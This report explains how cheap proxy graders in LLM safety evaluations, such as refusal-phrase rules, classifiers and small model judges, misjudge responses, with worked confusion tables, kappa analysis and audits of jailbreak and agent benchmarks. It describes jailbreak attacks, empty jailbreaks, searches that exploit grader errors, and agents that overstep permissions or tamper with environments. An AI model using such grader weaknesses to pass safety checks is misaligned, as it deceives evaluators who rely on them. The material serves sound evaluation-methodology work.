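# Cheap graders in place of expensive safety judges: how they hide errors and how to audit them

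## How a safety evaluation is graded, and why the grader gets replaced

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model produces harmful output under test conditions. Evaluators send the model a set of requests, collect its responses and label each one safe or unsafe. They report the share of unsafe responses in a research paper or release document, or use it to decide internally whether to ship the model. Large evaluations produce far more responses than people can read, so software usually does the labeling.

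The best graders are human raters or a frontier model (one of the most capable models available) with careful instructions, and both are expensive. Teams often use a cheaper grader instead, after checking that it mostly agrees with the expensive one on a test set. This report calls the expensive grader the *reference judge* and the cheap one the *proxy grader*. The proxy has to reproduce the reference judge's verdicts, even though those can be wrong too. Here, a "positive" always means an unsafe response.

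### From request to decision

A safety benchmark might include a request to write a phishing email that impersonates a bank. These benchmarks are usually small, with 100 to 500 harmful prompts according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025). The evaluator may send the request as it stands or wrap it in a jailbreak, a prompt built to get round the model's safety training. The model might apologise, remark that phishing is illegal, and then write the email anyway.

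A grader has to label each model response safe or unsafe. If a response opens with an apology but then gives unsafe content, a rule that looks for an apology near the start will pass it, while a person who reads to the end will mark it unsafe. Either way, only the verdict counts toward the average.

Readers mostly see the averages. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Opus 5 has a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests and a low rate of refusing benign ones. One wrong verdict on a phishing email barely changes rates like these, so readers can't detect the error from them.

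Many wrong verdicts in the same direction, however, can distort an evaluation's result. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran several graders over the same 42,899 responses in *Do Encoders Suffice?*. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 3.5% of them as harmful, while a prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 25.1%. A model can therefore look fairly safe under one grader and alarming under the other. The study's reference labels describe the requests, not the responses, so they can't show which figure is more accurate.

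### The kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a string rule. It searches the response for phrases such as "I can't help with" and outputs "refused" or "not refused", which evaluators then treat as safe or unsafe. It usually ignores the request and often most of the response. For example, the refusal rule in *SafeStart* (2026) checks only the first 300 characters. *SafeStart* used this rule only for description and took its verdicts from trained classifiers.

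One of the two main forms of trained classifier is the encoder, a fairly small network that takes in a whole text in one pass and outputs a score rather than text. Someone has to choose the threshold above which the score means "unsafe", and Jeon and colleagues tuned theirs on validation data. Their encoders receive only the final question and response, not the earlier turns over which an attacker may have spread a harmful request.

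A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to label conversations. In *SafeStart*, the guard model Llama Guard 3 receives the original request and the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments) of the answer, and the verdict is "unsafe" if Llama Guard's output starts with that word. A second classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, receives 512 tokens and outputs "yes" or "no". Any text past a classifier's limit does not affect its verdict.

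The next type of grader is a small general-purpose model with a grading prompt. The prompt contains the request, the response and a definition of harm, and the model returns a label or a score, sometimes with reasons. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four of these models, GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, as typical of the judges that developers build into agent systems. According to the study, throughput and latency limits make frontier-scale judges impractical in those systems.

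A larger prompted model works the same way but uses more compute. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the original harmful request and the response, then judged whether the response declined and whether it provided operationally useful harmful content. Its verdicts on harmful content matched human ones with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.86. The study used the larger model despite the extra compute because its cheap alternative did not work at all.

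Prompted models can also return a severity score instead of a label. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had models rate whole coding sessions from 1 to 10. The user chooses the cut-off and might treat 7 and above as a detection.

Human raters are the top tier of graders. They follow a written rubric, and careful studies take the majority vote of several raters for each response.

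When a grader outputs text, some code has to convert that text into a verdict, and the code needs a default for output it cannot parse. *SafeStart* counted such outputs as safe. This had little effect because only one of its 213,816 Llama Guard outputs could not be parsed (it had a stray "m" in front of "unsafe"). In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, however, parsing failures reduced the number of Gemini 3 Flash items from 300 to 245. That study dropped the failures. Counting them as safe would have made the tested model look much safer.

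### Counting the errors

The table shows ten invented responses, five from model A and five from model B. Each answers a request for a phishing email that an attacker has wrapped in a jailbreak. The proxy grader is a string-matching rule that flags every response without a refusal phrase near its start.

| No. | Model | Response | Truth | Proxy verdict | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Refuses | Safe | Safe | True negative |
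| 2 | A | Refuses and explains why | Safe | Safe | True negative |
| 3 | A | Writes the email | Unsafe | Unsafe | True positive |
| 4 | A | Writes the email | Unsafe | Unsafe | True positive |
| 5 | A | Apologises, then writes the email | Unsafe | Safe | False negative |
| 6 | B | Refuses | Safe | Safe | True negative |
| 7 | B | Refuses | Safe | Safe | True negative |
| 8 | B | Writes the email | Unsafe | Unsafe | True positive |
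| 9 | B | Describes the history of phishing | Safe | Unsafe | False positive |
| 10 | B | Produces garbled text | Safe | Unsafe | False positive |

The last column contains three true positives, one false negative, two false positives and four true negatives. These four counts form a confusion table, and the standard measures are ratios calculated from them.

- *Recall*, or sensitivity, is the share of truly unsafe responses that the grader flags: 3 of 4, or 75%. The missing 25% is the false negative rate.
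- *Specificity* is the share of truly safe responses that the grader passes: 4 of 6, or 67%. The other 33% is the false positive rate.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- The *unsafe rate* is the true share of unsafe responses: 4 of 10, or 40%.
- The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which the grader says the attack worked: 5 of 10, or 50%.

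Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the grader flags, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe. The unsafe rate is a fact about the models, whereas the attack success rate (ASR) also depends on the grader. Here the two rates differ by only ten points, because the missed email offsets one of the two false alarms.

*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compared two judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 request–response pairs. A keyword rule agreed with the experts on 62% of pairs and a GPT-4 judge on 92%. Both had a false negative rate of 13.2%, so the difference came entirely from false positives, at a rate of 53.2% for the keyword rule and 4.8% for GPT-4. Those percentages imply 38 unsafe and 62 safe responses. The keyword rule would therefore have given an attack success rate of 66% when the true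 rate was 38%. GPT-4 would have given 36%, which is close to the true rate even though GPT-4 missed the same share of unsafe responses as the keyword rule.

### What a verdict costs

Human grading is slow and expensive. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) paid non-experts $60 an hour to grade student essays. A batch of 47 took five hours and cost $300. GPT-4.1 graded the same number in ten seconds for $0.19, with somewhat lower error against expert scores. Human grading would still have cost about $80 at the rates of a crowd-work platform. Grading essays differs from judging safety, and a short refusal takes much less time to read, but the gap is large enough that human grading would still be slower and more expensive after a large correction for these differences.

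The spread among models is nearly as wide. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the small Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 and $0.50, so Fable costs 80 times as much per token. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports 211,386 verdicts from three open-weight Qwen models for an estimated $288, on inputs averaging about 7,600 tokens. On a machine rented at $22.03 an hour, Jeon and colleagues timed the classifier Ettin, a 150-million-parameter encoder, at 244.8 verdicts a second and Llama Guard 4 at 1.31.

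Dividing these figures out gives a price per verdict. The two Claude rows assume 1,500 tokens in and 50 out, at list price.

| Grader | What it grades | Cost per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ettin encoder | Chat conversation | $0.000025 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, prompted | Chat exchange | $0.000175 |
| Qwen models, prompted | Long agent-security input | $0.0014 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Chat conversation | $0.0047 |
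| Claude Fable 5.2, prompted | Chat exchange | $0.014 |
| Non-expert human, crowd-work rate | Student essay | $1.70 |
| Non-expert human, RAND's rate | Student essay | $6.38 |

A string-matching rule costs almost nothing to run. Llama Guard 4 unexpectedly costs more than a prompted Haiku. Its throughput barely rose when the testers sent it larger batches, so a better-tuned server would probably lower its cost. Even so, the usual ranking of graders by cost is only a rough guide in late 2026.

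Fractions of a cent add up because evaluations are large. Beyer and colleagues compared two automated judges on 5,269,564 responses. At the prices above, judging each response once would cost about $130 with the encoder, $920 with Haiku, $74,000 with Fable and $9 million with crowd workers. If Fable wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict, it would cost about $270,000. Batch processing halves Anthropic's prices, but Haiku and Fable would still cost more than the encoder.

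Longer inputs cost even more to grade. Apollo Research found that grading an entire coding-agent session cost from $0.04 with Gemini 3 Flash to $0.89 with an ensemble of three large models.

In some cases, cost is a weaker reason to use a cheap grader than teams may assume. Beyer and colleagues point out that judging takes little compute compared with running many attacks. GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to a request, needs 256,000 forward passes through the target model per prompt at its default settings, but only one verdict, so saving money on the verdict makes little sense. A cheap judge matters more for PAIR, in which one model keeps rewriting the request for another and can call the judge up to 60 times per prompt. Cost is also not much of a reason to keep a string rule, now that Haiku can grade 100,000 exchanges for under $20.

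### Three uses of a proxy

How good a proxy has to be depends on what the team does with its verdicts.

Reporting a rate is the least demanding use of a grader. Some wrong verdicts are acceptable if the evaluators know roughly how many the grader makes in each direction on responses like the ones they are reporting. In the invented batch, the string rule gives a rate of 50%, but the true rate is 40%. Someone who knew the rule's recall and specificity could correct the error.

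When a grader is used to choose between options, its errors also have to fall evenly across them. In the same batch, the rule flags 2 of 5 responses from model A and 3 of 5 from model B, so a team that wants the safer model picks A. But A actually produced three phishing emails and B produced one. The rule ranked the models in the wrong order, although its overall rate was off by ten points.

This also happens with real benchmarks. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's classifier with the one from StrongREJECT, another jailbreak benchmark. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by model and by attack, reaching 24% for some models and 25% for some attacks. It varied even among four models derived from Mistral 7B, so a modest difference between two models' success rates could easily come from the grader.

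The most demanding use of a proxy is as the target of a search, in which a program generates prompts, responses or grading instructions, keeps whatever scores best, and repeats. Goodhart's law holds that a measure used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. Because the search selects on the proxy's verdict, a mistaken verdict counts as much as a correct one, and mistakes are often easier to find.

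An attacker program that rewrites its prompt until the string rule flags a response from model B can stop at garbled text like response 10, which is probably easier to provoke than a working phishing email. The proxy therefore needs a low error rate both on an ordinary test set and on the strange responses the search finds, which may not resemble anything in that test set.

RAND's experiments include a case of this, with synthetic data as the proxy. Dev and colleagues let an optimiser rewrite the grading prompt to minimise error on synthetic examples, then tested the result on human-labelled HarmBench responses. GPT-4.1's average error rose from about 10% to 47% of the scoring scale, while the other four models got only slightly worse. The RAND team suspects overfitting to the synthetic examples.

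Paying for a stronger judge does not reliably protect a search either. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), a study of coding tasks, a search exploited a misconception about touching intervals. The frontier judge praised the resulting bug, while a smaller, cheaper judge resisted the exploit. When each judge was asked to solve the task, the frontier judge succeeded in one of three attempts and the smaller one in all three. The whole probe cost about 18 pence, and three attempts per judge is very weak evidence.

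## Why high overall agreement can hide missed unsafe responses

Most responses in a typical safety evaluation are safe, so a proxy grader can agree with the reference judge on almost every response and still miss most of the unsafe ones.

### A worked example

Suppose model A produces 10,000 responses, of which 100 are unsafe, and the reference judge labels every one correctly. The proxy flags 60 responses, 40 of them unsafe and 20 safe.

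| | Truly unsafe | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy flags | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Proxy passes | 60 | 9,880 | 9,940 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The two graders give the same verdict on 9,920 responses, so agreement is 99.2%, but the proxy's recall is only 40% and its precision is 67%. The proxy flags 0.6% of responses as unsafe when the true rate is 1%, and the gap would be wider if the 20 false alarms didn't offset a third of the 60 misses.

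A grader that always answered "safe" would agree with the reference judge on 99.0% of these responses, so a team that requires 95% agreement would accept it. The baseline for agreement is the share of responses in the larger class (here, the safe ones), and the proxy's agreement is 0.2 points above that.

Agreement also doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms. Another proxy might make 80 errors too, but with 20 misses and 60 false alarms. Its agreement would again be 99.2%, but its recall would be 80% and its reported unsafe rate 1.4%.

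A second model, B, also produces 100 unsafe responses in 10,000. B tends to put a warning before its harmful content, which causes the proxy to miss most of it. The proxy catches 10 of B's unsafe responses and again raises 20 false alarms, so it reports an unsafe rate of 0.3%. B looks twice as safe as A, although the two are equally unsafe. Agreement is still 98.9% on B and 99.05% across both models, so it barely reflects the problem.

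A grader with the same error rates on both models could not do this, except through sampling noise. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, start from the rate that a grader reports:

reported rate = recall × unsafe rate + false positive rate × (1 − unsafe rate)

If a grader has the same recall and false positive rate on two models, the gap it reports between them is the true gap multiplied by the difference between recall and the false positive rate. This difference is Youden's J, more often written as recall plus specificity minus one. The proxy's J on model A is about 0.40, so with constant error rates it would shrink a real gap to 40% of its size but keep the models in the right order. On model B its J is 0.10, so its error rates differ between the two models. Collot and colleagues name such differences as a limit of their analysis, and give the example of judges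 that favour output from their own model family.

### Cohen's kappa and the unsafe rate

Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy for inflated agreement. Its formula is

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect if each grader kept its own flagging rate but placed its flags at random. On model A, the reference judge flags 1% of responses and the proxy 0.6%. By chance they would both flag 0.01 × 0.006 = 0.00006 of the responses and both pass 0.99 × 0.994 = 0.98406, so Pₑ is 0.98412. Kappa is then (0.992 − 0.98412) / (1 − 0.98412), or about 0.50.

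The grader that labels every response "safe" has Pₒ and Pₑ both equal to 0.99, so its kappa is 0. The proxy's kappa on model B is 0.15. Kappa therefore separates graders whose raw agreement is within half a percentage point. It can still be too reassuring, because the proxy's kappa on model A falls between 0.41 and 0.60, which is "moderate" agreement on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, even though the proxy misses three in five unsafe responses.

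Kappa also changes with the share of unsafe responses, even if the grader does not change. The next table varies only that share, with the proxy's recall fixed at 40% and its specificity at 99.8%.

| Unsafe rate | Agreement | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 17% | 0.23 |
| 1% | 99.2% | 67% | 0.50 |
| 10% | 93.8% | 96% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 69.9% | 99.5% | 0.40 |

The grader misses 60% of the unsafe responses in every row. When unsafe responses are very rare, false alarms on the many safe responses outnumber the correct flags, which lowers kappa. When unsafe responses are very common, the large number of misses also lowers kappa. When exactly 50% of responses are unsafe, kappa equals Youden's J. Kappa measured on a balanced validation set is therefore a poor guide to the kappa to expect on a model that gives one unsafe response in a thousand. Overall agreement is an even worse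 guide, because in these rows it is highest where precision is lowest.

Kappa can be very low in practice when violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared Gemini 3 Flash with human annotators on four criteria. Kappa was 0.85 for improper file reading, 0.37 for instruction following, −0.01 for tampering with the environment, and −0.02 for exhausting resources, with an average of 0.30. The paper attributes the low values to the "prevalence paradox", in which kappa falls sharply when one class dominates, even though raw agreement is high.

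A low violation rate explains only part of the result. It can push kappa towards zero but cannot make it negative, because kappa always has the same sign as Youden's J. A negative kappa means the judge flagged a smaller share of the real violations than of the harmless cases. With so few flags overall, it probably caught none of the violations. This could be bad luck on a handful of cases, but it is no evidence that the judge can detect violations.

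Kappa can also be higher for the judge that misses more violations. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. A sensitive judge caught 63 violations and raised 133 false alarms. A cautious judge caught 47 and raised 69 false alarms, and it had the higher kappa.

| | Sensitive judge | Cautious judge |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76% | 57% |
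| Agreement with labels | 85% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Reported rate (true rate 8.3%) | 19.6% | 11.6% |

The kappas can be calculated from the published counts. The cautious judge scores higher on both agreement and kappa, but always answering "safe" would give 91.7% agreement, higher than either judge. Collot and colleagues recommend Youden's J, or the equivalent balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity), because it does not depend on the share of responses that are unsafe and measures how much of a true difference between models remains after grading.

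Their case is convincing for comparing models. But if a team wants to publish one uncorrected rate, the cautious judge gives a figure closer to the true rate, because more of its errors cancel out. Publishing the four counts from the confusion table lets readers calculate either measure and takes little more space than a single number.

Many validation reports still lead with raw agreement. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 model judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers with human preferences, and found about 85% agreement but a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.48. The correction explains only part of the gap, since 85% agreement on an evenly split two-way choice would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure also leaves out pairs that people rated as ties.

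### Two audits against human labels

High agreement can also mislead on jailbreak test sets, which contain far more unsafe responses than the worked example because attackers design their prompts to succeed. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six published graders on two sets with human labels. JailbreakQR has 400 responses, including refusals, and judging from the scores, about half are successful jailbreaks. JailMeter-Eva has 330 responses, with all explicit refusals removed, and 73 are successful jailbreaks.

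The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark is a prompted model that gives one overall verdict. On the set without refusals, it reached 85.5% accuracy but only 64.7% precision. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 69.6%, down from 81.2% on JailbreakQR. F1 does not count safe responses that the grader correctly passes. The published figures correspond to 55 successful jailbreaks caught, 18 missed and 30 false alarms. A grader that labeled every attack a failure would have scored 77.9% accuracy.

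Accuracy and F1 also diverge for the best graders. JADES, which breaks each harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each, had higher accuracy on JailMeter-Eva than on JailbreakQR (95.2% versus 92.3%) but lower F1 (89.3% versus 92.5%). StrongREJECT's accuracy was also higher on JailMeter-Eva (93.0% versus 89.5%) and its F1 lower (85.0% versus 89.8%). Accuracy alone would suggest that JailMeter-Eva was easier for both graders.

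Mu attributes the lower precision and F1 to class imbalance and also says the non-refusal responses are harder to classify. Removing refusals does not lower precision by itself, because precision is calculated only from the responses the grader flags. But successful jailbreaks are rarer in the second set, which lowers precision substantially. With the same recall and false positive rate, the JailbreakBench judge would have had a precision of about 87% if half the responses had been successful jailbreaks. The two sets also differ in their target models and attacks, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of refusals.

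Easy refusals inflate agreement. If someone added 670 plain refusals to JailMeter-Eva and the JailbreakBench judge labeled them all safe, the judge's accuracy would rise from 85.5% to 95.2%, but it would still miss the same 18 jailbreaks. Leaving out contested responses can similarly inflate a grader's agreement.

The ranking of the graders is moderately trustworthy. Mu used the same underlying model for the five prompted graders, which makes the comparison fair but means they did not run as originally released. Each set also comes from a team that proposed one of the graders. JADES came first on both its own team's set and the rival team's, which counts in its favour.

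An audit of the judge used in *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite error profile to that of the worked example. The study tested whether AI office assistants leak private information or overstep their authority more often as they accumulate notes from earlier tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5 judged the responses, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs, each with one response written with access to memory and one without. The last two columns below are calculated from the published counts.

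| Judge's decision | Agreement | Recall | Precision | F1 | Rate by human | Rate by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response without memory is unsafe | 95.4% | 95% | 69% | 0.80 | 9.7% | 13.3% |
| Response with memory is unsafe | 86.7% | 99% | 61% | 0.75 | 20.7% | 33.6% |
| Memory caused the violation | 90.6% | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 9.5% | 18.8% |

On the question in the last row, the judge found all 81 real cases and raised 80 false alarms, so it agreed with the annotator on 775 of the 855 pairs. A judge that always answered "no" would have agreed on 774 while missing all 81 cases. Overall agreement therefore barely distinguishes a judge that finds every real case from one that finds none. Because false alarms inflate the measured violation rates, Al-Tawaha and colleagues treat those rates as upper bounds.

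The audit also includes a real example of the model B problem. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe responses written without memory but 16.5% of those written with it. Memory did make the agents less safe, but the judge's errors nearly doubled the apparent increase in the unsafe rate, from 11 percentage points under the human labels to 20.

The study's main claim is that the risk grows as memory accumulates, and it argues that the judge's mistakes cannot produce this trend. In nearly half of the 159 disagreements, for instance, the judge treated standard office procedures as violations, an error with no obvious link to the amount of stored memory. The argument is plausible, but it rests on the kinds of mistake the judge made. Measuring the judge's error rates separately for short and long memories would test it directly.

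### Failing categories, languages and criteria

Pooling results also hides failures within a single evaluation. The 40% recall in the worked example could be an average of 80% on fifty unsafe English responses and 0% on fifty unsafe Swahili ones. In the memory audit, precision on memory-caused violations was 50% overall but ranged from 29% on a synthetic university registrar's emails to 67% on a mailbox from the energy company Enron.

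*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, compared six model judges on two kinds of request. Some requests concerned advice in regulated fields and automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, while others concerned overt harms such as violence. The study measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two sets of verdicts.

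One test checked whether a judge gave the same verdict on a response and its translations into five other languages. The judge Command-A, when asked whether the response was a refusal, was 99.9% consistent on the advice requests, but alpha was 0.00. On the overt harms, it was only 96.0% consistent, but alpha was 0.91. Almost none of the advice responses were refusals, so the near-perfect consistency on them showed only that the judge kept answering "no".

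Safety verdicts also varied between judges. On English responses to overtly harmful requests, the verdicts matched 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. On the advice responses, they matched 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04, partly because Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe and the other judges did not. Averaging the two categories would hide this difference. Because the study has no human labels, it can't show which judge is right.

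Government AI safety institutes collected human labels for a joint test in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model judge disagreed with the human labels on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 8.3% in French, but on 5% or less in four other languages. Japanese has plenty of training text, so a team could not have identified the worst language just by looking for languages that are rare online.

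The judge and the human annotators disagreed most often about responses that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often passed. In one case, a user had a lock of hair from a named person and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained the requirements and added legal cautions. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human annotator rejected it for seeming to endorse and enable the test. Most languages had few annotators, so some of the differences between languages may come from how strict those annotators were.

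Small samples limit what a breakdown by language can show. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared the safety classifier Qwen Guard with human annotators on 50 harmful prompts in each of four languages. Agreement averaged 85.5%, with 100% in Korean, 86% in both Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. The Swahili figure rests on 15 disagreements, and the annotators read machine translations into Korean, so translation errors may account for some of them. Even so, a Swahili-speaking team that saw only the average would not know to check the classifier's performance in Swahili.

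Agreement can vary just as widely across grading criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote of Gemini, Qwen and Kimi had a pooled kappa of 0.74 but a kappa of 0.34 on one criterion. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, a paper on judging the psychological safety of chatbots, cite this result but give the pooled kappa as 0.75, which is the figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro judging alone.

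Reese and colleagues had the models apply seven yes-or-no criteria to 64 chatbot responses to messages written as if by people with psychosis. The three-model vote reached a kappa of 0.97 against the human consensus on whether a response failed to suggest professional help. The kappa of 0.34 was for whether a response encouraged or embellished the user's delusion. One such response told a user who believed they had magical powers to build a "physical or metaphysical" barrier against enemies. A judge that is unreliable on this criterion could pass such a response and still have a pooled kappa that counts as "substantial" on the usual scale.

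The 0.34 is imprecise because it comes from 64 responses to only 16 messages, and responses to the same message are not fully independent. The human raters also had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training. Reese and colleagues suggest that the criterion was too abstract. If so, a clearer definition might help more than a better judge.

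## Where string-matching rules go wrong

A string-matching rule consists of a list of phrases, the part of the response to search, and a default verdict for when the search finds nothing. Most of its errors come from these choices.

Published rules differ in where a refusal phrase must appear and in how they score other responses. The rule in *PandaGuard* (2025), a framework for testing jailbreaks, has 30 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". It counts a response as a refusal if it begins with one of them and as a successful attack otherwise. The main grader in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) also has 30 phrases but accepts them anywhere in the response. It counts a provider's error message as a refusal and requires at least ten characters for a success, so a blank output doesn't count as a jailbreak.

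A phrase's effect depends on where the rule looks for it. *PandaGuard*'s list includes "but I cannot", which almost never opens a response, so it has almost no effect in a rule that checks only openings. A rule that searches the whole text will match a word like "never" too often, because many ordinary answers contain it.

### One rule, six responses

Suppose a bakery's chatbot is told to keep a scone recipe secret, and a tester asks for the recipe. A response is "unsafe" if it reveals the recipe. The rule labels a response "safe" if the first 50 characters contain "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "I can't" or "As an AI", and "unsafe" otherwise.

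| Response | Rule | Careful judge | Differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That one stays in the family. Shall we talk about jam?" | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| "I can't share that. Between us, though: 450 g flour, 100 g butter, 250 ml buttermilk, 12 minutes at 220 °C." | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| "I'm sorry you had to wait! It's 450 g flour, 100 g butter, 250 ml buttermilk, 12 minutes at 220 °C." | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
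| "Sure, here is the secret recipe: combine the ingredients and bake until done." | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |
| "450 g Mehl, 100 g Butter, 250 ml Buttermilch, 12 Minuten bei 220 °C." | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| “I’m sorry, but I can’t share that.” | Unsafe | Safe | Yes |

The rule is wrong on five of the six, although its unsafe rate of 67% is not far from the true 50%.

The last response is a standard refusal, but the rule misses it because the response has curly apostrophes and the phrase list has straight ones. One line of code that converts the apostrophes would fix this. The other errors are harder to fix, because a longer phrase list catches more refusals but also matches more answers that aren't refusals.

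The rule gets the German response right by luck, since it would also flag a German refusal. A model judge is better for multilingual tests. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, the judge's kappa with a human on harmful content was 0.92 for English responses and still 0.82 for Chinese ones.

### The default verdict sets the direction of error

A refusal rule labels a response harmful unless it recognises a refusal, so it tends to overcount harm. Jeon and colleagues' comparison of graders included one that checks how a response begins. It flagged 74.9% of the responses as harmful. It caught 96.3% of the harmful responses (recall), but only 6.2% of its flags were correct (precision).

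The rule's exact precision is uncertain because the study's labels describe the requests rather than the responses. No other grader in the comparison flagged more than about 28% of the responses. Even if 28% were harmful, the rule's precision would be at most 37%.

By contrast, a rule that looks for signs of harm counts a response as safe unless it finds a match, so it tends to undercount unsafe responses. On the six responses above, a rule that flags only "Sure, here is" would give an unsafe rate of 17%, and the one response it flagged would be the useless answer.

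The substring detector in *Single Canonical Prompts* labelled under 1% of responses unsafe, while the model judge labelled 8% to 13% unsafe, depending on how the request was phrased. The detector therefore caught fewer than one in ten of the responses that the judge called unsafe. The study doesn't list the detector's strings, but it reports that the detector also missed most soft refusals, which suggests that it needed a match to assign either label.

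A rule that counts an attack as successful unless the response contains a refusal phrase tends to overcount successes, but a broad phrase list can also make it miss some. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested a rule that searches the whole response for 37 refusal phrases, including "never", "is not" and "I must". On 1,040 responses to the GCG attack, most of them refusals, the rule missed 7 of the 48 successes that a human annotator had found, but it also raised 27 false alarms, so it overcounted overall.

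Wan and colleagues also ran the rule on two models whose refusal mechanism they had disabled, so that nearly every response complied. The rule gave success rates of 76.5% and 83.1%, lower than the rates from six of the seven other automated graders. Nobody labelled these responses by hand, but the rates were probably low because long, compliant answers often contain a phrase like "is not". So the rule can understate the success of a strong attack as well as overstate that of a weak one.

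Two other studies checked keyword rules against human labels. Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, applied the 31-phrase list from HarmBench to 200 responses that 32 models gave to requests for toxin designs. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, included a keyword rule among its candidate judges. Both studies labelled whether the model complied, and the table treats compliance as "unsafe".

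| Study | Recall on unsafe responses | Specificity | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 85% | 97% | 0.69 |
| Quan and colleagues | 96% | 56% | 0.54 |
| *SORRY-Bench* | 66% | 75% | 0.37 |

Specificity varies most. Quan and colleagues found that the rule missed 41 of 94 refusals, mostly those phrased indirectly, and gave a compliance rate of about 72% when the true rate was 53%. Wan and colleagues tested only Llama-2 and Llama-3 models from 2023 and 2024, which probably refuse in more standard phrases. A team that validated its rule on those models would learn little about how the rule performs on newer ones.

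Figures from Failure-First, an online red-teaming project, also suggest that keyword rules overcount compliance, but they should be read with caution. A keyword rule marked 3,851 responses as compliant, and language-model graders did not confirm 67.3% of these. The unconfirmed responses include 953 replies to benign queries and 585 errors or ungradeable items. Another 354 contained harmful content wrapped in refusal wording, so the rule was arguably right to mark them as compliant. Only 700 were plain refusals, which is 30% of the responses the rule marked as compliant after excluding the benign, error and ungradeable items.

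Failure-First's pages also give different values for the kappa between the rule and the model graders. It is 0.834 with one corpus included, 0.126 without it, and 0.269 on a different set of responses. The corpus that raises the kappa comes from models modified not to refuse, and both graders trivially agree on it.

Failure-First's *classifier overcount problem* reports that regrading cut an attack success rate from 36.2% to 15.9%. The project regraded only the responses that the string-matching rule had marked as compliant, so the rate could not have risen.

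In Failure-First's *Grader Comparison Report*, a string-matching rule and a model grader agreed on 82% of 300 calibration items but on only 25.4% of 63 responses from GPT-5.2 Pro, whose refusals often don't use the standard "I cannot".

### Empty jailbreaks and what replaced refusal strings

Wan and colleagues attribute the 37-phrase list to the 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues that introduced GCG. Many later papers adopted the approach. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 14 used refusal phrases for grading, often alongside other graders.

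*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and Bowen, 2024) makes the best-known objection. An empty jailbreak is a response that doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful. In an example from the StrongREJECT documentation, the string-matching grader gives the maximum score to "Sure, here's how to build a bomb..." with nothing after it. Wan and colleagues found a real case in which the model agreed to a bomb-making request and then gave a sauce recipe.

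Souly and colleagues found that existing graders significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgments. Part of their explanation is that jailbreaks that get past safety training also tend to make the model less capable. A string-matching rule that looks for refusals can give an attack that scrambles the model's output the same score as one that extracts a working answer.

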